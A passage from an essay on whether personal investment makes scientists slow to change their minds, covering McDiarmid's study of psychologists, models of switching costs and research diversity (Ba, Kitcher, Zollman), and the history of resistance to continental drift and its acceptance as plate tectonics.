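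The table gives the average probability that an effect was more than trivial. McDiarmid had a random subset of the participants predict how they would respond to various possible results.

| Direction of the evidence | Before | Predicted | After | Bayesian benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should lower confidence | 63% | 31% | 28% | 5% |
| Should raise confidence | 68% | 70% | 80% | 97% |

The psychologists changed their minds a great deal, but not enough. They moved about three-fifths of the way to the benchmark when the evidence was against an effect, and about two-fifths when it was in favour. Both shortfalls look larger when expressed as odds. The averages imply that the unfavourable evidence should have cut the odds on an effect by a factor of about 30, but the psychologists cut them by a factor of about four. Researcher A's error in the earlier example, treating a five-to-one result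 as two to one, was roughly the same size. Favourable evidence should have multiplied the odds by more than 15, but the psychologists only about doubled them.

Investment does not seem to be the main reason psychologists under-reacted to the evidence. If they had been protecting published findings, they should have readily accepted evidence that supported those findings, but they under-reacted to that as well. They also changed their beliefs more than they had predicted they would, so they did not become more resistant when hypothetical results became real. UC Merced's (2021) summary of the published version of the study instead describes their predictions as accurate, which leads to much the same conclusion.

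McDiarmid also looked for the double standard that Mahoney reported among reviewers. Some participants rated the replication's methods before they knew the results and again afterwards. If people look harder for flaws in unwelcome studies, the strongest believers should have rated the methods lower once the results went against them. One analysis found a faint sign of this, two others did not, and strong believers were no more likely to find new differences between the replication and the original study. This design tests for the double standard better than Mahoney's because it compares each person's judgement with their own earlier judgement of the same study.

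When the evidence was against a finding, people who had wanted it to succeed lowered their confidence more than others did. But they had also started with more confidence, so they had more room to lower it. McDiarmid therefore compared people with equal starting confidence, as testing the investment view requires. In that comparison, each additional point on the five-point investment scale was associated with a final confidence 2.2 percentage points higher. A psychologist who strongly wanted the finding to hold up would end about four percentage points above a colleague who started equally confident but had no preference.

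That gap is in the direction the investment view predicts, but it is small beside the 23 points by which the average psychologist fell short of the benchmark. It is also uncertain, because McDiarmid had not planned this analysis in advance and the result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.043). He overlooks the gap in his discussion, where he says that invested participants were no more resistant even when he controlled for their starting beliefs. In *Can scientists change their minds?*, a commentary on the published study, Gordon and Pfeiffer (2021) write that updating was "not undermined by personal investment". It would be more accurate to say that investment made little difference.

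Psychologists who considered themselves experts on confirmation bias and motivated reasoning updated their beliefs no more than the other psychologists did. Psychologists who scored higher on a questionnaire about intellectual humility updated slightly more.

An important limit of the study is that wanting a finding to be true is a mild form of investment. McDiarmid gave participants findings from a common pool, and few of them can have had a laboratory, a reputation or twenty years of work that depended on the ones they received. Participants may also have guessed that the study was about changing one's mind and tried to look open-minded. The study shows that psychologists with a modest stake respond to evidence almost as much as those with none, but someone in Baumeister's position could still respond quite differently.

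The benchmark may also be too demanding, because it assumes that a replication tests exactly the same effect as the original study. A psychologist who doubts this should change their confidence less. Such doubts cannot easily explain the whole shortfall, though. When participants gave a replication the best possible ratings for quality and similarity to the original, and its results should have lowered their confidence, their confidence still ended at 17% on average, against a benchmark of 4%. McDiarmid calculates that the shortfall would disappear only if the curves representing people's starting beliefs were about 2.75 times narrower than he assumed. But some of the caution that counts as error in his model may have been justified, especially among psychologists who knew a finding well enough to see why a particular replication might miss it.

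## The view that holding on is often reasonable

Some of the psychologists who fell short of McDiarmid's benchmark may have had good reasons for caution, and several philosophers and economists would say the same of invested researchers in general. They argue that holding on can be rational for the individual, because changing approach takes a lot of work and early evidence often misleads. They also argue that a few holdouts can help a scientific community find the truth, even if the holdouts themselves reason badly.

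### What it costs to change direction

The simplest good reason to stay with an approach is that switching would mean years of retraining and weaker early work. A researcher might fully accept that a new method yields 30% more useful work per year than her own, but need three unproductive years to learn it. With 20 years left before retirement, switching would give her 17 × 1.3 = 22.1 years of her present output, against 20 if she stayed. With ten years left, it would give her 9.1 against 10. She would break even with 13 years left. Older researchers should therefore keep the old method more often, even where everyone agrees that the new one is better.

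Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Pivot Penalty in Research* that the further researchers moved from their earlier work, the less impact their new work had. The main analysis covered 25.8 million papers from 1970 to 2015 and 1.7 million US patents, according to Nature Asia (2025).

The team measured distance by the journals that a paper cites. An earlier draft, *Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology* (2022), explains the method. For each author, the team counted how often papers from the previous three years cited each journal, and compared those counts with the counts for the new paper. The pivot score is one minus the cosine similarity of the two sets of counts. It is 0 if the new paper cites the same journals in the same proportions, and 1 if it cites none of those journals. An author who had cited two journals equally, and now cites one of them and one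 new journal equally, scores 0.5.

The draft used a larger sample of 37 million papers and counted a paper as a hit if it was among the 5% most cited in its field and year. Of the papers with the smallest pivots, 7.4% were hits, compared with 2.2% of those with the largest. The same pattern appeared in 93% of 154 fields. Large pivots did even worse by comparison among the top 0.1% of papers, so a better chance of exceptional success did not make up for their lower hit rate.

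Readers may ignore a newcomer whose name they don't know, but reputation probably explains only some of the penalty, and not most of it. When Hill and colleagues compared papers that the same author had published in the same journal and year, the penalty was about 28% less steep. Patents were also 43% less likely to cite the papers with the largest pivots, although inventors presumably care less about academic standing. The team found that researchers who moved tended to combine ideas in unusual ways but drew less on the field's established knowledge.

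Heavy demand for COVID-19 research only partly made up for the penalty. By May 2020, 4.5% of all new papers were about COVID-19. These papers were too recent to have many citations, so the team judged them by how often their journals had published hits in the past. COVID papers appeared in better journals than other papers with similar pivots, but the penalty for moving further was still steep. The 45% of COVID papers with the largest pivots ended up in weaker journals, on average, than non-COVID papers whose pivots were of median size or smaller. Older scientists were disproportionately likely to move into COVID research, but this is weak evidence against the idea that age makes people rigid, because a scientist can take up an urgent new topic without giving up any belief.

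The Unjournal, which organises public evaluations of research, obtained one outside review of the working paper. *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* (Kao and Reinstein, 2025) reports that the reviewer found the data strong but thought the team had not explored the benefits of pivoting enough. The reviewer raised other possible explanations, including the timing of rewards and changes in what journals prefer, and questioned the choice to measure distance by journals instead of fields. These concerns are reasonable, because early citation counts will exaggerate the penalty if readers take longer to notice work by newcomers, and a researcher might start citing different journals without changing subject.

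The bigger problem for an invested researcher, though, is that the study mostly compares people who moved with people who stayed in areas that were still productive. If a researcher's approach has failed, staying will also reduce the impact of their work. Hill and colleagues partly address this by looking at unexpected events that pushed researchers out of an area, and they found substantial penalties there too. That makes it less likely that the penalty only reflects who chooses to move. But it doesn't show whether moving would be worse than staying for a researcher in a dying field.

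Some of the penalty for changing fields also has nothing to do with investment. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) found that applicants to doctoral programmes who changed discipline did worse in admissions, even though they did not yet have much expertise or reputation to lose. It also found suggestive evidence that a recommendation from someone who published in the new discipline removed about three-quarters of this penalty. Among those who enrolled, people who had changed discipline were less likely to graduate and no more likely to produce exceptional work. Changing fields seems to be hard for nearly everyone, so a veteran who refuses to do it is not necessarily protecting their career.

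### Waiting until the evidence is strong

Switching theories takes time and effort, which also gives researchers a reason to wait for strong evidence. *Robust Model Misspecification and Paradigm Shifts* (Ba, 2021) analyses an agent who works with one theory at a time but keeps a rival in mind. In each period the agent acts on the current theory, sees what happens and uses Bayes' rule to adjust the theory's details. The agent switches to the rival only when the likelihood ratio for the results so far favours it by more than a fixed threshold, which is always above one.

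Agents who see the same evidence will therefore switch at different times if their thresholds differ, like the three researchers who accepted a theory at 70%, 90% and 99% confidence. A colleague who watched only an agent's work would see no change, then a sudden conversion.

A threshold is sensible because a true theory sometimes meets a run of unlucky results. If the current theory is true and both theories make definite predictions, the chance that the ratio ever reaches 20 in the rival's favour is at most one in 20, however long the research goes on. An agent with a threshold barely above one would often abandon a true theory after a single unlucky result, and would go through the effort of switching each time. More rivals justify more caution. If each of ten rivals has a one-in-20 chance of displacing a true theory, the chance that at least one does could be as high as 50%, and it would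 take a threshold of 200 to guarantee that this chance is at most 5%. Ba shows that if the number of rivals is unlimited, even the true theory may not survive, because some rival will happen to fit the noise.

The same rule can also protect a false theory forever, if the theory correctly predicts the results of the actions it leads the agent to take. In one of Ba's examples, an investor is so pessimistic about the stock market that he never enters it and never sees the evidence that would correct him, whereas an overly optimistic investor trades and gradually learns. Scientists could get stuck like the pessimist if they ran only the kinds of experiment that their theory handles well. In the model, a false theory can withstand every possible rival only if the agent's beliefs are already entrenched.

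Researchers may wait for strong evidence before changing their work, but they should not be slow to change their credence. Suppose a researcher began with 90% confidence in the old theory and will switch to the rival only when the evidence favours it by 20 to one. If the evidence now favours the rival by 15 to one, the researcher may keep using the old theory, but should give it only a 37.5% chance of being right (odds of 9 to 15). The difficulty of switching can justify a higher threshold, but it should not affect that probability.

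### Theories that recover

The philosopher Imre Lakatos argued that patience is also reasonable because a theory in trouble may recover. He saw science as a contest between research programmes, each a series of theories with shared rules about which lines of research to pursue and which to avoid. *Socioeconomic driving forces of scientific research* (2018) quotes his view that a programme succeeds if it leads to a "progressive problem-shift" and fails if it leads to a "degenerating" one. Roughly, a progressive programme keeps producing new predictions, some of which turn out to be true, while in a degenerating one researchers only explain away failures.

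One of Lakatos's cases was William Prout's 1815 proposal that the atomic weights of all elements are whole-number multiples of hydrogen's. Chemists measured chlorine at about 35.5, and better measurements didn't bring the figure closer to a whole number. In the twentieth century they learned that natural chlorine is a mixture of two isotopes with weights close to 35 and 37. Prout's supporters had been largely right about individual atoms, even though the best evidence was against them for decades.

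Lakatos concluded that scientists may rationally stay with a degenerating programme as long as they admit how badly it is doing. His friend Paul Feyerabend replied that this rules nothing out, because someone who may wait ten years may always wait another ten. Lakatos set no time limit, but he thought that journals could refuse to publish such a programme's papers and foundations could refuse to fund it. Prout's case is also an example chosen because the theory recovered. Most theories that seem to have failed never recover, so a few exceptions can't show that a particular struggling theory has a good chance.

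### Why a community may need holdouts

Even an approach with a poor chance of success can deserve some attention from a large enough community. Philip Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines that in 1787 the evidence stood at 51 to 49 in favour of phlogiston until an experiment by Lavoisier reversed the figures. If every chemist had followed the evidence, they would all have changed sides almost at once. Anyone directing chemistry as a whole would have wanted some of them to keep working on phlogiston while the evidence was so evenly balanced. Kitcher accepts that Priestley probably held on longer than was reasonable, but he thinks chemistry benefited because Priestley and a few others "gave the phlogiston theory every last chance".

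For example, ten researchers can each choose between a stronger method and a weaker one, and they succeed if either method works. A method used by *n* people succeeds with probability 0.8(1 − 0.5^*n*) if it is the stronger one and 0.4(1 − 0.5^*n*) if it is the weaker one. The first person on a method provides half of its maximum probability of success, and each later person adds half as much as the one before. The table assumes that the two methods succeed or fail independently.

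| People on the stronger method | People on the weaker method | Chance the stronger works | Chance the weaker works | Chance at least one works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.799 | 0 | 0.799 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.798 | 0.200 | 0.839 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.797 | 0.300 | 0.858 |
| 7 | 3 | 0.794 | 0.350 | 0.866 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.788 | 0.375 | 0.867 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.775 | 0.388 | 0.862 |

A person working alone would have a 40% chance of success with the stronger method and a 20% chance with the weaker one. If all ten people choose by comparing these odds, they all pick the stronger method, and the community's chance of success is 80%. Putting six people on the stronger method and four on the weaker one raises it to 87%. The tenth person on the stronger method adds less than a tenth of a percentage point, but would add about four points by working alone on the weaker one. Most of the gain comes from the first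 two people who switch to the weaker method.

Kitcher argues that selfish motives can produce a split like this. Suppose that each successful method earns a prize, and that everyone who used it is equally likely to win. If all ten use the stronger method, each has about an 8% chance of a prize, while anyone who switches to the weaker one has a 20% chance. People keep switching until seven use the stronger method and three use the weaker, when nobody gains by moving. The community's chance of success is then 0.866, almost the best available, although nobody was trying to help the community. Kitcher adds that "personal investment" and loyalty may sometimes have the same effect, and Miriam Solomon has argued that bias was useful in this way in geology.

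The result depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that the methods can fail for different reasons. If the weaker one could work only when the stronger one also did, a six-four split would give the community a 0.79 chance of success, slightly less than putting everyone on the stronger method. Kitcher made the opposite simplification, that the two methods cannot both succeed. The second assumption is that small groups can achieve something. Kitcher considers methods that progress slowly until they have a critical mass of workers. If each method here needed all ten people to reach full potential, then under his formula a single holdout would lower the community's chance from 0.80 to 0.78. When a critical mass matters but the community is big enough to support both methods, he suggests that laboratory directors can help, because they can move a whole group at once.

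The ten researchers also know from the start how good each method is, whereas real scientists have to find out by using them. The philosopher Kevin Zollman simulated scientists who learn this way. Each uses whichever of two methods they currently think is better, sees how often it succeeds, and applies Bayes' rule to their own results and those of the colleagues they are in contact with. If everyone sees the same unlucky early results, they may all drop the better method, and then nobody produces the data that would correct the mistake. Communities with fewer connections took longer to agree but were more likely to agree on the better method.

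If researchers all give up on an idea after one poor result, they can lose a good idea by chance. Suppose a new treatment works for 60% of patients and the old one for 50%, but nobody knows this yet. A team that tries the new treatment on ten patients has a 17% chance of seeing four or fewer recover. If every doctor reads that result and gives up on the treatment, the error may last for decades. If three teams each try it on ten patients before comparing results, the chance that all three see four or fewer recover is below 0.5%.

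Zollman's historical example is the peptic ulcer. Doctors had suspected since the nineteenth century that bacteria caused ulcers, but in 1954 a gastroenterologist named Palmer examined biopsies from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria living in the stomach. He had used a stain that shows the responsible species poorly. A Greek doctor, John Lykoudis, treated ulcer patients with antibiotics from 1958, apparently with success, but he couldn't publish his results, and the authorities eventually fined him. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall published their evidence for the bacterium in 1984 and won a Nobel Prize in 2005. Historians who searched the medical literature from the decade before Palmer's study have since argued that most doctors had already abandoned the bacterial theory. If so, the field still gave up a good theory too early, but Palmer's study was not the cause.

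In Zollman's simulations, stubborn scientists can have the same effect as poor communication, because they keep testing a method that others have dropped. But he found that the two together are harmful because they "make the diversity too stable" (quoted in Concept Cartography's *transient diversity*), so the community never agrees on the better method. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor also question how far his result supports practical advice (*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, 2017). Communities need protection against dropping a method too soon mainly when a problem is hard and good data are scarce, which is also when it does the most harm for scientists not to see each other's results.

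### Working on an approach without believing in it

One objection is that these arguments justify working on an unpopular approach but give no reason to believe in it. The three or four people working on the weaker method could know exactly how weak it is. The prize-seekers in Kitcher's model do know, and they still spread out across methods. Stubborn belief is useful in Zollman's simulations only because his scientists always work on whatever they think is best, which real scientists don't have to do.

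Kitcher doubts that the distinction between belief and pursuit solves the whole problem. A scientist who only wants to hold true beliefs seems to have good reason to pursue the more likely theory as well as believe it. Working on the less likely theory makes sense if the scientist wants the community to find the truth, no matter who finds it. But then each scientist might prefer that someone else work on it, so some may need prizes or grants as an incentive.

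Defenders of stubborn belief can also reply that people may work badly on ideas they don't believe. A sceptic may give up after the first failed experiment, or never put in the unpaid hours that a difficult method needs. Lykoudis kept prescribing antibiotics after the medical authorities had rejected his treatment, and it is hard to imagine a doctor doing that for a theory he thought had a 10% chance of being right. The researchers who kept working on neural networks while most of their field worked on something else may be another example.

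This is partly true, but it doesn't apply to everyone. Planck, for example, made good use of Boltzmann's statistical method before he accepted the view behind it. Strong belief can also make the work worse if it leads researchers to adjust each experiment until they get the result they expect. And someone working alone on the weaker method can be enthusiastic about it while truthfully saying that it will probably fail, and that they add at least as much by working on it as anyone else could by joining the majority. These models don't cover motivation, so they can't show whether that is enough to keep most people going for twenty years.

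### When holding on stops being defensible

Switching costs and usefulness to the community can justify continued work, but they never justify a higher credence.

To find where the case for continued work runs out, Kitcher derives a condition for two rival theories, one of which is true. A community that puts everyone on the likelier theory gains a lot if it is true and loses as much if it is false. A community that develops both gains less, because it settles the question later, but it avoids the worst outcome. Splitting is better when

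chance that the true theory overcomes its problems × value of settling the question later > gap between the two theories' probabilities × value of having everyone on the right theory

If that chance is 50%, and settling the question later is worth half as much as having everyone on the right theory from the start, the community should stop splitting once the gap reaches 0.25, which happens when the leading theory reaches 62.5%. If both figures are 90% instead, splitting is worthwhile until the leading theory reaches about 90%. The ten-researcher example supports holdouts far more strongly. Even if the weaker method's highest possible chance were 1% instead of 40%, one person working on it would still slightly improve the community's prospects. This is because the example treats delay as harmless and lets one person achieve a lot alone. The defence of holdouts is therefore strongest for cheap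 work by small teams, and weakest where everyone else has to wait for the answer.

The argument for diversity also supports only a few holdouts. In the table, the fifth person on the weaker method lowers the community's chance of success. In a field that has invested heavily in an old method, the usual problem is that almost everyone is still using it. If all ten researchers were on the weaker method, their chance would be 0.40, and the first to leave for the stronger one would raise it to 0.64. That gain of 24 points is six times what a lone holdout adds when everyone else uses the stronger method. In such a field, the argument therefore supports early leavers much more than the people who stay.

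Holding on may also harm other people. A laboratory could reasonably have gone on studying stomach acid after 1984, but a doctor who refused to prescribe antibiotics once the evidence was strong would have harmed patients. A supervisor who no longer expects a method to work but still gives it to doctoral students harms them too, though less seriously.

Finally, a threshold has to stay fixed. An agent who follows Ba's rule sets it before the results arrive. A researcher who would have changed approach at 20 to one, but then asks for 100 to one when the evidence reaches that level and later for 500, is following a different rule that no evidence could satisfy. Colleagues can rarely catch this, because few researchers write down in advance what would make them stop.

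## Did investment predict who resisted continental drift?

In the 1920s, most geologists rejected the idea that continents move, but in the late 1960s most accepted it. Geologists argued about it in print in the decades between, so sociologists could later check whether the scientists most invested in fixed continents had resisted longest. They found that before the 1960s, geologists who had published more were more hostile to the idea, but during the 1960s, older scientists adopted the new theory earlier than younger ones.

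### From Wegener to plate tectonics

The German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents had once formed a single landmass and since drifted apart. The coasts of South America and Africa fit together, and some rock formations continue from one to the other. The two continents share many fossils from before the time Wegener thought they separated, and far fewer from after. Ice sheets also left deposits in South Africa, Brazil, India and Australia during the same period, which makes little sense if those lands have always been where they are now.

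Most geologists were fixists, who thought the continents had always stayed in place. Many explained the shared fossils by land bridges that had since sunk. They also objected that the forces Wegener suggested were far too weak to push continents through the ocean floor. American geologists were the most hostile. Rollin Chamberlin's paper for a 1926 symposium in New York included the remark that anyone who believed Wegener "must forget everything which has been learned in the last 70 years" (quoted in *Philosophical Interpretations of the Plate Tectonics Revolution*). *American Intransigence* (2007) argues that historians have made too much of this symposium, because Americans had already discussed drift extensively, and that its papers did not justify rejecting every version of the idea.

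In the 1950s, new evidence came from paleomagnetism, the study of magnetism in old rocks. Lava takes on the direction of the Earth's magnetic field as it cools, so an old rock shows where the magnetic pole lay when it formed. Keith Runcorn's group in Newcastle traced the pole's path from European rocks, and Runcorn at first thought the pole had wandered while the continents stayed in place. But North American rocks gave a different path, and the two paths matched only if Europe and North America had once been joined. Runcorn then accepted continental drift, but most geologists still did not, partly because few knew the method and partly because its specialists disagreed among themselves.

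In 1960 the American geologist Harry Hess suggested that new sea floor forms at ridges in the middle of the oceans and spreads outwards, carrying the continents with it, so they would not have to plough through anything. Three years later Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews, and independently Lawrence Morley, saw how to test this. The Earth's magnetic field reverses from time to time, and new rock records its direction, so a spreading sea floor should have magnetic stripes. Rock that forms at the ridge moves away on both sides, so each stripe should have a matching stripe at about the same distance on the other side.

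In 1966 Walter Pitman, at the Lamont observatory in New York State, examined several magnetic profiles across the Pacific-Antarctic Ridge and found that one, Eltanin-19, was remarkably symmetrical. That November, Lynn Sykes reported that the faults between sections of ridge moved in the way sea-floor spreading predicted. In 1967 Dan McKenzie and Robert Parker described the Earth's surface as a set of rigid plates, which gave plate tectonics its name. By 1970 the theory had near-total acceptance, according to Works in Progress' *On the origin of continents* (2026).

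### Why one magnetic profile was so persuasive

Sea-floor spreading implied a symmetrical profile, and fixists had no reason to expect one. The stripes also matched the history of magnetic reversals that geologists were finding in both lavas on land and sediment from the ocean floor. The historian Henry Frankel argued in 1987 that this agreement ended the debate, because fixists could not explain it.

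A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how strong such evidence can be. Suppose one side of a profile has eight stripe boundaries, and each has a one-in-three chance of matching its counterpart on the other side by luck. The chance that all eight match is 1 in 6,561. Pitman looked at several profiles and the best one became famous, so the calculation should allow for that. With four profiles, the chance that at least one matches this well by luck is about 1 in 1,640. Suppose also that if the sea floor does spread, there is a 60% chance of finding such a clear profile among the four. The likelihood ratio is then 0.6 × 1,640, or nearly 1,000 to one in favour of spreading.

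Researcher A, who began 90% confident in the old theory, would end up 99% confident in the new one. Even someone who began by giving the new theory only a 1% chance would end up 91% confident in it. Evidence this strong can bring people close to agreement even if they started far apart.

An opponent could still suggest that some unknown process makes symmetrical stripes on a fixed Earth. Neil Opdyke, who also worked at Lamont, recalled that his colleague James Heirtzler called the profile "too perfect" and attributed it to electrical currents in the upper mantle to avoid concluding that the sea floor spreads. If researcher A thought there was a 5% chance of such a process, the likelihood ratio would fall from nearly 1,000 to about 12, and A would end at only 57%. Sykes's result mattered so much because electrical currents might explain magnetic stripes but would not explain why the faults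 moved as spreading predicted.

### Who resisted, and who converted first

The sociologist John Stewart (1986) compared geologists' stated attitudes to drift, up to the 1950s, with facts about their careers. According to *Philosophical Interpretations of the Plate Tectonics Revolution*, he found that the more a scientist had published before giving an opinion on drift, the more negative that opinion tended to be. Scientists who knew the geology of the Southern Hemisphere or had trained outside the earth sciences tended to support drift. Stewart thought that publications and geological training mattered because they were an "investment in orthodoxy".

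A publication count is a better measure of investment than age, because it reflects work the scientist has produced. But a test of the investment view must compare people who had the same starting credence and the same evidence, and Stewart did not do this. A geologist with sixty papers might have been more confident of fixism from the start than one with few papers, and probably knew more of the observations that drift seemed to contradict. Stewart accepted that his results could be interpreted in several ways.

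The Southern Hemisphere result probably has more to do with evidence than with investment. According to Frankel, whose history Works in Progress summarises, geologists had no standard way of taking notes, so two of them could describe the same site very differently. Most therefore trusted only work by people they knew or about places they knew. Few North American geologists did research in the Southern Hemisphere, where the evidence for drift was clearest, according to NCSE's *The Rocky Road to Acceptance, Part 2*. But southern specialists stood to gain from drift, because it would make their fossils and glacial deposits central to geology. Some scientists may also have travelled because they were already interested in drift. Alexander du Toit, one of Wegener's main supporters, went from South Africa to South America to compare the rocks.

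Scientists from other fields had less to lose if fixism failed, but they had also spent less time learning the arguments for it. Not all of them were sympathetic to drift. Harold Jeffreys, one of its most influential opponents, had trained as a mathematician.

Peter Messeri (1988) found that in the 1960s, older scientists adopted plate tectonics earlier than younger ones. Sobchuk and Beheim (2025), in *Does literature evolve one funeral at a time?*, suggest that older scientists could risk unorthodox views because their jobs were safer. Dewey's account in *A harbinger of plate tectonics* (2015) supports this explanation. He repeats the saying that supporting drift in the United States before the 1960s would doom an academic career, and adds that the reverse has been true since 1970. He also recalls that when he was a young lecturer at Cambridge in the late 1960s, Jeffreys and another opponent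 of drift advised him to abandon the idea because it would ruin his career.

If job security explains Messeri's result, it is better evidence about public stance and pursuit than about credence. A young geologist could have believed in drift by 1964 but waited until 1968 to publish on it. An older colleague who published first might even have changed their mind later than the younger one did.

Surveys can measure belief directly. In one that Matthew Nitecki and colleagues published in 1978, a large majority of the geologists surveyed accepted plate tectonics. But most of them had changed their minds about ten years earlier, and people may misremember when they were persuaded. The survey also missed anyone who had died unconvinced, so it is better evidence of how far the theory had spread than of who was slow to accept it.

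Sharon Levin, Paula Stephan and Mary Walker revisited Planck's principle in 1995, but their study does not seem to concern geologists. In *Max Planck on innovation and age*, Howard Fischer links it to the 78 scientists in the debate over evolution, so it cannot confirm Messeri's finding about plate tectonics.

### Can both findings be right?

Stewart and Messeri measured different things, which may explain why they seem to disagree about whether established scientists resist new ideas. Stewart related publications to attitudes while the evidence for drift was still open to dispute, whereas Messeri related age to adoption in the 1960s, when the strongest evidence arrived. In that decade, older scientists' job security may have mattered more than their attachment to their past work.

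The strength of the evidence could also explain the difference. The table compares two geologists who both start by giving drift a 10% chance. One updates correctly. The other updates too slowly because of investment, treating a five-to-one result as only two to one and discounting stronger evidence in the same proportion on a logarithmic scale, so that 25 to one counts as four to one.

| Evidence in favour of drift | Confidence in drift with correct updating | Confidence in drift when investment slows updating |
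|---|---|---|
| 5 to one | 36% | 18% |
| 25 to one | 74% | 31% |
| 1,000 to one | 99% | 69% |
| 100,000 to one | 99.99% | 94% |

When the evidence favors drift by 25 to one, the two geologists disagree, and a sociologist would find that investment predicts hostility to the theory. At 100,000 to one, both geologists accept drift. Job security or some other difference could then decide who adopts the theory first, even though investment still slows updating just as much. A field can therefore agree quickly while some of its members under-react to every piece of evidence.

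This fits both studies, but neither shows that it happened. A direct test would compare scientists of the same age and job security in the 1960s to see whether those who had published more in support of fixism converted later. It would also need some record of how confident they had been before the new evidence arrived. Without such a test, Messeri's result counts against the idea that investment builds up with age and dominates everything else, but investment may still have had a weaker effect.

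### Was the early resistance reasonable?

In 1988 the historian Naomi Oreskes argued that the evidence of the 1920s differed in kind from that of the 1960s. Wegener relied on similarities between rocks and fossils on different continents, and observers could judge the same similarity differently. In the 1960s geologists had magnetic measurements and could calculate plate movements by computer.

McKenzie made a related point about paleomagnetism, which gave a rock's former latitude but not its longitude and relied on untested assumptions about the ancient magnetic field. He thought long chains of reasoning in the earth sciences are rarely correct. For example, if each of an argument's five independent steps has an 85% chance of being sound, the whole argument has only a 44% chance. Geologists who were unconvinced by paleomagnetism may therefore have been judging it fairly.

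If the early evidence for drift was weak and the later evidence strong, the long delay and sudden agreement are roughly what we would expect from geologists who respond to evidence. But Oreskes writes in a later account, *Continental Drift*, that the problem was "not a lack of evidence". She thinks drift conflicted with American geologists' earlier commitments.

American scientists were committed to John Pratt's version of isostasy, the theory that the Earth's crust floats on denser material below. Pratt had explained mountains by differences in the density of the crust, and the Americans had used his version to make precise predictions across the United States. Drift would have squeezed the crust and thickened it in some places, which did not fit Pratt's version. Americans also believed that geologists should weigh several hypotheses against each other, and thought Wegener had chosen his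 theory first and looked for evidence afterwards. Finally, they used the present as a guide to the past, for example by inferring ancient climates from fossils. If the continents had been arranged differently, the tropics might not have had tropical animals, which could make those inferences unreliable.

These commitments were partly investments, because Americans had built methods and careers on them, but they were also beliefs supported by evidence. Likewise, Chamberlin's seventy years of learning could mean skills and publications that would lose their value, or observations that gave good reason to doubt Wegener. *The Explanatory Coherence of Continental Drift* (2023) supports the second reading, finding that Wegener's hypotheses fitted together well from his own point of view but conflicted with much of what his opponents already accepted.

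A better sign of bias is that Americans held drift to a stricter standard than other ideas. In 1933 Charles Schuchert and Bailey Willis proposed that narrow strips of land had once linked the continents and later sunk. Oreskes notes that the only evidence for these strips was the fossils they were meant to explain. Geologists still widely accepted the idea, although they had criticised Wegener for putting theory before evidence. They also objected that drift had no plausible cause, but, as Rachel Laudan pointed out, they had already accepted isostasy even though it conflicted with the view that the Earth's interior was solid. They later accepted plate tectonics before anyone knew what force moved the plates. The missing cause was a fair reason for doubt, but opponents seem to have given it more weight against drift than against ideas they liked.

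Ronald Giere, a philosopher of science, argued in 1988 that scientists choose between theories by considering both how likely each is to be right and what they would gain or lose by choosing it. On his account, drift looked unlikely in the 1920s, and choosing it meant giving up a lot of professional knowledge. Geologists still stood to lose that knowledge in the 1960s, but new evidence made drift so probable that they chose it anyway.

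For example, suppose that working with the right theory is worth 10 units to a geologist and working with the wrong one is worth nothing. A newcomer loses 1 unit by changing from fixism to drift, and a veteran loses 4. The newcomer should change once drift is more than 55% likely to be right, but the veteran should wait until it passes 70%. If both think it is 60% likely, the newcomer should change and the veteran should not. Stewart's heavily published geologists might have updated correctly and still spoken against drift, because the opinion a geologist states can depend on which side they have chosen as well as on what they believe.

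Paul Thagard objected that Giere's probabilities are only metaphorical and his account is hard to test. That is a serious problem for the 1920s, since opponents rarely put a number on how likely they thought drift was. But the distinction is still useful, because it shows that we could measure public hostility perfectly and still not know whether investment had affected belief.

The philosopher Miriam Solomon agreed that geologists were biased, but she thought their biases helped. In 1994, she argued that they gave extra weight to their own findings and to evidence from their own specialities. Their earlier attitudes to drift, influential colleagues and invitations to particular conferences also affected how they received new data. Solomon thought that fully rational geologists would have taken much longer to agree on plate tectonics, and longer to reject a rival theory that the continents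 had separated because the Earth was expanding.

The expanding-Earth theory could explain the Eltanin-19 profile about as well as plate tectonics could. The historian Homer LeGrand thought that its supporters lost partly because they were few, lacked authority and were inactive in the crucial years. Those disadvantages would have counted just as much if the Earth really had been expanding, so his explanation is a weak defence of bias. A better reason for rejecting the theory, which Dewey gives, is that paleomagnetic measurements showed the Earth had stayed the same size. Prior attitudes and influential opponents had also helped to keep drift on the margins for decades, so the biases Solomon describes could delay a good theory as easily as they could speed up its acceptance.

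Pellegrini (2019), in *Styles of Thought on the Continental Drift Debate*, looks for causes other than evidence and personal interest. He describes fixism and its rival, mobilism, as styles of thought that had competed for centuries and shaped which theories scientists would take seriously. This may help explain why Wegener's opponents dismissed similarities that his supporters found compelling. It explains the timing less well, because most American geologists still believed in fixed continents in 1966 and were changing sides by spring 1967.

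### Converts and lifelong opponents

The change was too fast for deaths and retirements to explain it. The physicist James Trefil says that the field switched in less than five years. If scientific careers last about 35 years, roughly 14% of geologists would retire in five years. Suppose that 20% already accepted drift at the start, that everyone who retired rejected it, and that every replacement accepted it. Acceptance would still reach only 34%. Even if the field also grew by 30% and all the extra recruits accepted drift, the share would be about half, so near-total acceptance required many geologists who had rejected drift to change their minds.

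One convert was James Gilluly, who wrote a classic geology textbook. Ruse (1981) explains in *What Kind of Revolution Occurred in Geology?* that early editions rejected drift, though with some sympathy. Gilluly later wrote that plate tectonics "seems about as well demonstrated as anything ever is in geology". He had taken a public position in a well-known book, so he had some reputation to lose by changing it.

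Tuzo Wilson, the Canadian geophysicist who predicted the fault movements that Sykes confirmed, had been a fixist until the early 1960s, when he was in his fifties. According to Rachel Laudan, he had recently been working on three rival theories at once, in which the Earth was shrinking, expanding or driven by currents beneath its crust. That may have made it easier for him to change his mind, because he had not committed himself to a single theory. But he may also have worked on several theories because he was already unusually open-minded.

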